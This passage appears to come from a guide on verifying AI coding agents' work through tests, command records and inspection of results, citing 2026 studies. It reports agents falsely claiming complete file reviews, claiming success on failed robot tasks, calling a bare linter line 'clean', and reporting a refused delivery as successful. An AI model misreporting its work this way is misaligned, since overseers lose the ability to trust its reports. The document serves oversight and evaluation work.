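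The evidence available to a reviewer can matter more than the reviewer's ability. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested a separate model as the judge of an agent's repeated attempts to improve its work. When the judge could not see the measure of success, it accepted 40% of the changes that made the work worse. On a task where it could check the work against a visible specification, it stopped mistaking stagnation for progress. The agent's own verdicts were still unreliable on that task because it approved its work without checking the specification.

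#### Records of what the agent did

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of the commands the agents ran. They asked agents based on 12 recent models to review collections of files, all small enough to fit in the models' working memory. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the record.

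In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, its report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents led them to open more files but did not make their reports on incomplete reviews more honest.

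The researchers designed these tasks to demand thoroughness, so the rates do not apply to all agent work. However, users describe similar problems. *Babysitting AI Agents*, an October 2026 study of user reports, paraphrases a user whose agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had left one unchanged.

A record of commands is useful only if the agent cannot edit it. The software that runs the commands should write the record and store it where the agent has no write access, so that an agent that deletes the wrong folder doesn't also delete the evidence. Even then, the record can show whether the agent opened a file, but not whether it understood what it read.

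#### Looking at the result

A direct look at the result can reveal a failure that does not show up in a list of successful commands. In *RUIBench* (2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, operated robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82% of its failed attempts and Codex in 71%, usually without taking another look. A separate judge that saw only the last camera images the agent had already received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

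An agent can also overstate a real result. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a program that looks for faults in code and filtered its output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported that everything was clean. The line showed only that the program had finished without changing anything, and the program could still have found many faults. Requiring the agent to quote the line next to its claim would have let a reader notice the difference.

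Each kind of outside evidence has its own blind spots:

| Evidence | What it can establish for the billing program | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | A test customer pays once | Customers in situations that nobody tested |
| Record of commands | The agent ran the tests | Whether the tests covered the right thing |
| Inspection of the resulting state | The payment database contains one charge per order | A false report, or damage in another database |

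Checking only the final state can reward a false report. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent tried to deliver audio clips by a route it had no permission to use, and the system refused. In one run the agent reported the refusal, and in another it claimed that the delivery had succeeded. An automatic check gave both runs full marks because it used only the final state, not the record of what had happened.

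For the billing program, a developer could combine all three. Someone other than the agent would write the tests, since a model that misunderstands how payments work may build the same misunderstanding into its tests. A separate program would run them and count the charges through an account that can read the payment database but not change it. A second model, given the test results and command record in a fresh conversation, could review the code for problems that the tests don't cover. If it approved the change while the database showed two charges for one order, the developer should trust the database over the model's review.
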